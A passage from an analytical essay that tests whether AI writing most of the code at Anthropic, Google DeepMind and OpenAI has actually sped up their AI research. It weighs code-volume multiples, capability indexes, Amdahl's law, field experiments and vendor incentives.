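The calculation also compares different periods. The 45 is the average for one summer, relative to 2024. The 1.9 is a rate of progress over about a year, relative to a period that includes most of 2025, when engineers were already writing more code than in 2024. In the first three quarters of METR's year, Anthropic's count was only 2.5, 5.8 and 8 times the 2024 level.

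Applying the same two formulas to each quarter separately allows for this. They turn the four multiples, 2.5, 5.8, 8 and 45, into research speed-ups of about 1.3, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.8, which average 1.9. The same calculation gives an average of 1.06 for March 2024 to September 2025. The predicted acceleration is the ratio of the two averages, or about 1.8, even with every line counted as useful. That is close to METR's 1.9 and to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Matching the periods therefore removes much of the apparent conflict between 45 and 2.

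This agreement is only weak evidence that the 45 is a fair count. If output had kept growing at its earlier rate and reached only 14 times the 2024 level in the summer, the predicted acceleration would be 1.6 instead of 1.8, and METR's measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish the two. Code written in August may also take months to affect a model's scores, so some of the summer's output may not yet have helped any model METR examined.

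Anthropic's count covers engineers who work on customer products, billing and security as well as research, while AECI measures only how well the models do on tests. An engineer could write much more code for the company's payment system without raising any benchmark score.

A longer period would allow a better test. If code per engineer stays at 45 times the 2024 level for a full year and all of it is useful, the formulas predict progress about 2.7 times as fast as in METR's earlier period. At 14 times the 2024 level, they predict progress about twice as fast. Benchmark scores might eventually distinguish these two rates, but the confidence interval would have to be much narrower than METR's, which includes both.

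## Comparable evidence from other companies

AI also writes most of the code at other AI companies. If more code reliably brought faster progress, their models should also be improving faster than before. Google DeepMind looked for such a speed-up in its own work and didn't find one.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. Google published the report in October, the same month as Anthropic's prospectus.

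Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on self-improving AI, gives the figures behind the second finding. AI completed 91.3% of the code changes inside DeepMind as of September, but only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous, defined as needing fewer than three rounds of human instructions. The other 88.1% still needed somebody to steer or contribute. That could mean sending three short messages or rewriting the core of the pull request, so the percentage doesn't measure how much human labour was left.

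DeepMind's 91.3% is close to Anthropic's "over 90%", but neither share shows how much total output has grown. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. If Google's engineers had kept writing the same amount of code by hand, total output would have tripled as the share rose from 25% to 75%. They probably wrote less by hand as AI took over, so total output probably grew by less than that.

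DeepMind judges its pace with an internal capability index, which scores each model so that the company can compare it with the trend of earlier models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

An acceleration takes time to show up in an index like this. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year, and new models typically score within 3 points of that trend. If the pace doubled, the newest model would be only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months, within the usual scatter. Argon's high score could therefore reflect ordinary variation, more computing power, or an early speedup from AI. Google's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement.

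AI wrote about the same share of the code at DeepMind and Anthropic, yet DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its research, while METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier level. This makes it harder to infer research speed from code. However, DeepMind and METR used different indexes, and DeepMind assessed itself, so the real gap may be smaller.

Huxiu explains the lack of acceleration with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a step that takes up a share *p* of the total time becomes *g* times as fast, the whole process becomes

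1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*g*)

times as fast. Suppose a new model takes 40 weeks, of which ten go on writing code and the rest on planning, training runs and tests. If coding becomes 45 times as fast, the ten weeks shrink to less than two days, but the model still takes about 30 weeks, so the company is only 1.3 times as fast. Training a large model takes months however quickly engineers wrote the software for it, and new data centres take years to build.

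### What DeepMind's chief said in November

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

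This and the October finding can both be true despite their apparent contradiction, because AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. For instance, if the easy improvements are running out, DeepMind might have slowed to 80% of its old pace without AI. By keeping DeepMind at its old pace, AI would have made it 1.25 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and the index would still have risen in a straight line.

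The dates also differ. DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and three of them came after Argon. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster launch schedule, but a company can release more versions of a model without its best one improving any sooner. According to Faisal, each of the four offered a different trade-off between speed and depth.

The two accounts do disagree about Argon. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and investment, whereas Kavukcuoglu credited AI's help for the run of releases that began with it. The October finding deserves more weight because Google based it on a stated measure, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number. Both sources have an interest in what they report. A company has reasons to find little acceleration when it is assessing the dangers of its own models, and to emphasise acceleration when it is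 talking to a financial newspaper.

### Code and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than Google about what happens after the code is written. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

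By mid-August, agents in that organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of "research output" per human day, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran, not what they achieved. In the same month, Anthropic counted 19 agent hours per employee hour in its research organisation. The companies may count waiting time differently, which could explain part of the sixfold gap, but its size suggests that Anthropic's researchers also relied more heavily on agents.

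In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This measure is closer to research output than a count of code is, because an experiment at least tests an idea. The number rose as use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments even if they write code no faster.

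Agents also seemed to be removing delays. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions for colleagues. But people still had to steer the harder work. They intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

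OpenAI says that counts of code are easy to collect, but that it is unclear how closely they track research progress. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these counts.

OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, with charts of lines of code changed, research experiments and a capability index. A pseudonymous commenter, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read the charts as showing that lines of code per contributor had risen roughly eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, and argued that OpenAI's models are not far behind, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar speedup should be visible at OpenAI.

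The argument has some force, but the number of experiments can stay flat for other reasons. If chips limit how many experiments OpenAI can run, faster coding won't raise the number, but researchers may choose better experiments or run larger ones. They may also put the extra code into tools for analysing results. Still, this is the closest parallel to Anthropic's figure at another laboratory, and a large rise in code there did not bring a similar rise in the number of experiments.

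Measures that try to account for difficulty may show smaller gains than line counts do. Navigara's *Performance Analysis* scores engineers' changes by complexity. It estimates that one 19-person team delivered as much in the second quarter of 2026 as 37 engineers would have a year earlier, or about 1.9 times as much per person. In Navigara's *OpenAI — Engineering Performance*, OpenAI's latest score per engineer is 2.4 times that of an index of 500 open-source projects, after starting 18% below it. Navigara appears to sell this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in persuading companies that its score captures productivity. It also warns that its multiples can't be compared between organisations, because each starts from its own baseline.

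Epoch AI used a more open method in an analysis of engineers' effort on Codex. Three AI models separately estimated how many hours a person would have needed for each of 7,524 pull requests, and the researchers took the middle estimate. They gave the models each pull request's description, commit messages, number of lines in each file and a sample of the changes. Anthropic could apply this method to its own code from 2024 and 2026. That would help correct for changes that are long but trivial, although a model given the line counts may still overestimate the work behind wordy code.

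### Output and delivery at ordinary software companies

Most large software companies publish only AI's share of their code or targets for AI use. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that in April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20% to 30% in some projects. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year. Neither number measures whether customers got new features sooner, and a target gives engineers a reason to use agents even where they don't help.

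The best experimental evidence comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company randomly chose which developers got access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

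They also made 14% more commits, though that difference could be due to chance, and ran 38% more builds, which turn source code into a working program. Because the companies assigned access at random, the rise in pull requests probably didn't come from keener developers choosing the tool. But Cui and colleagues didn't measure whether products reached customers sooner. The experiments date from 2022 and 2023, before agents could do whole tasks. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, employed some of the researchers.

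*The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) uses records from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams to compare teams that used AI heavily with teams that used it little.

| Measure | Difference on teams that used AI heavily |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | 21% more |
| Pull requests merged per developer | 98% more |
| Average size of a pull request | 154% larger |
| Time taken to review a pull request | 91% longer |
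| Bugs per developer | 9% more |

If the figures for the number and size of pull requests describe the same teams, their developers merged about five times as much code (1.98 × 2.54) and completed 1.21 times as many tasks. At the company level, Faros AI found no significant relationship between AI use and either delivery or quality. The longer reviews may be one reason, since they delay the code's release.

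Faros AI sells software for tracking engineering teams, so it profits if companies believe that AI's benefits get lost without better tracking. The comparison is also observational, and teams that use AI heavily may be building new products, where pull requests are larger anyway. Even so, the gap between code and completed tasks is so wide that differences between teams would have to be very large to explain all of it.

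Surveys have begun to link AI use to faster software delivery. DORA, a research programme run by Google Cloud, surveys software workers every year on how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, and how often a release fails. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% fall in stability. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 respondents, reported that greater AI use was associated with faster but still less stable delivery.

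The change within a year suggests that better tools, or more practice with them, were helping teams turn some of the extra code into finished work. This evidence is weak because respondents judged their own teams and Google sells AI coding tools. But Google had little reason to invent the finding about stability, which fits the evidence that AI-written code needs more repairs.

None of these studies covers the agents that engineers used in the summer of 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to what ordinary companies can achieve now. The review bottleneck in the Faros AI data may persist, though, and it gets worse as output grows unless machines do most of the reviewing.

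### Why Anthropic's figure may be higher than others'

Anthropic's engineers can use new Claude models before customers can, as they did with Mythos Preview. This early access raises Anthropic's figure compared with those of other companies measured on the same date. Output is growing so fast that a company following the same path one quarter later would have reported a multiple of 8 when Anthropic reported 45. But the advantage from any given model is temporary, since other companies can eventually use it or one like it.

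Price makes a more lasting difference. OpenAI valued its researchers' use of agents at the rates it charges customers. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 a year for the median researcher and $1.75 million at the 90th percentile. Few ordinary companies would pay $1.75 million a year for one engineer's tools. An AI company doesn't pay the market price for its own models, but it still pays for the chips, which it could have used for customers or for research.

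Cheap usage increases the amount of code more than the value of the work. A company that pays full price will stop adding agents when another one costs more than its code is worth. Engineers who never see a bill can keep adding them, and much of the extra code will be tests, small tools and second attempts. An Anthropic customer might therefore have a multiple much lower than 45 and lose little of the benefit.

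Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its codebase is young. Agents tend to do better in code without decades of old systems and unwritten rules, and a new project is the extreme case. According to a summary on daily.dev, an OpenAI team started with an empty repository and had Codex agents write about a million lines in five months, in 1,500 pull requests and with no handwritten code. That is nearly the average size of the established projects in METR's first trial. A bank with a 30-year-old payment system can't expect, and wouldn't want, its agents to add code at that rate.

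A young codebase can also make a large multiple harder to reach, because the baseline may already be high. Engineers building new systems write a lot of code by hand, whereas those maintaining an old system may change only a few lines a day. If Anthropic's engineers were already adding unusually many lines in 2024, a 45-fold rise was harder to reach. An old company with a very low baseline could report a large multiple after one big migration.

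Anthropic has also organised its work around agents. Its engineers direct several at once, an automated reviewer reads every change, and employees build tools to keep track of the work. This raises the amount of code per engineer, and probably also means that more of the code becomes finished work than at a company that gave people agents but kept its old approval process. Hospitals, banks and aircraft makers often can't remove those approvals because regulators or customers require them, so their engineers could have the same agents and still release changes at the old speed.

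OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it has most of the same advantages. It has early access to its own models, it doesn't buy them at market price, and its researchers use agents every day. Yet lines of code per contributor there had risen only about eightfold by November, if Grendel1209 read the chart correctly. The baselines may differ, and OpenAI's chart covers researchers while Anthropic's figure covers engineers. But the shared advantages can't explain a gap of more than fivefold. Anthropic's heavier use of agents might explain a good part of it, and so might a wider definition of contributed code.
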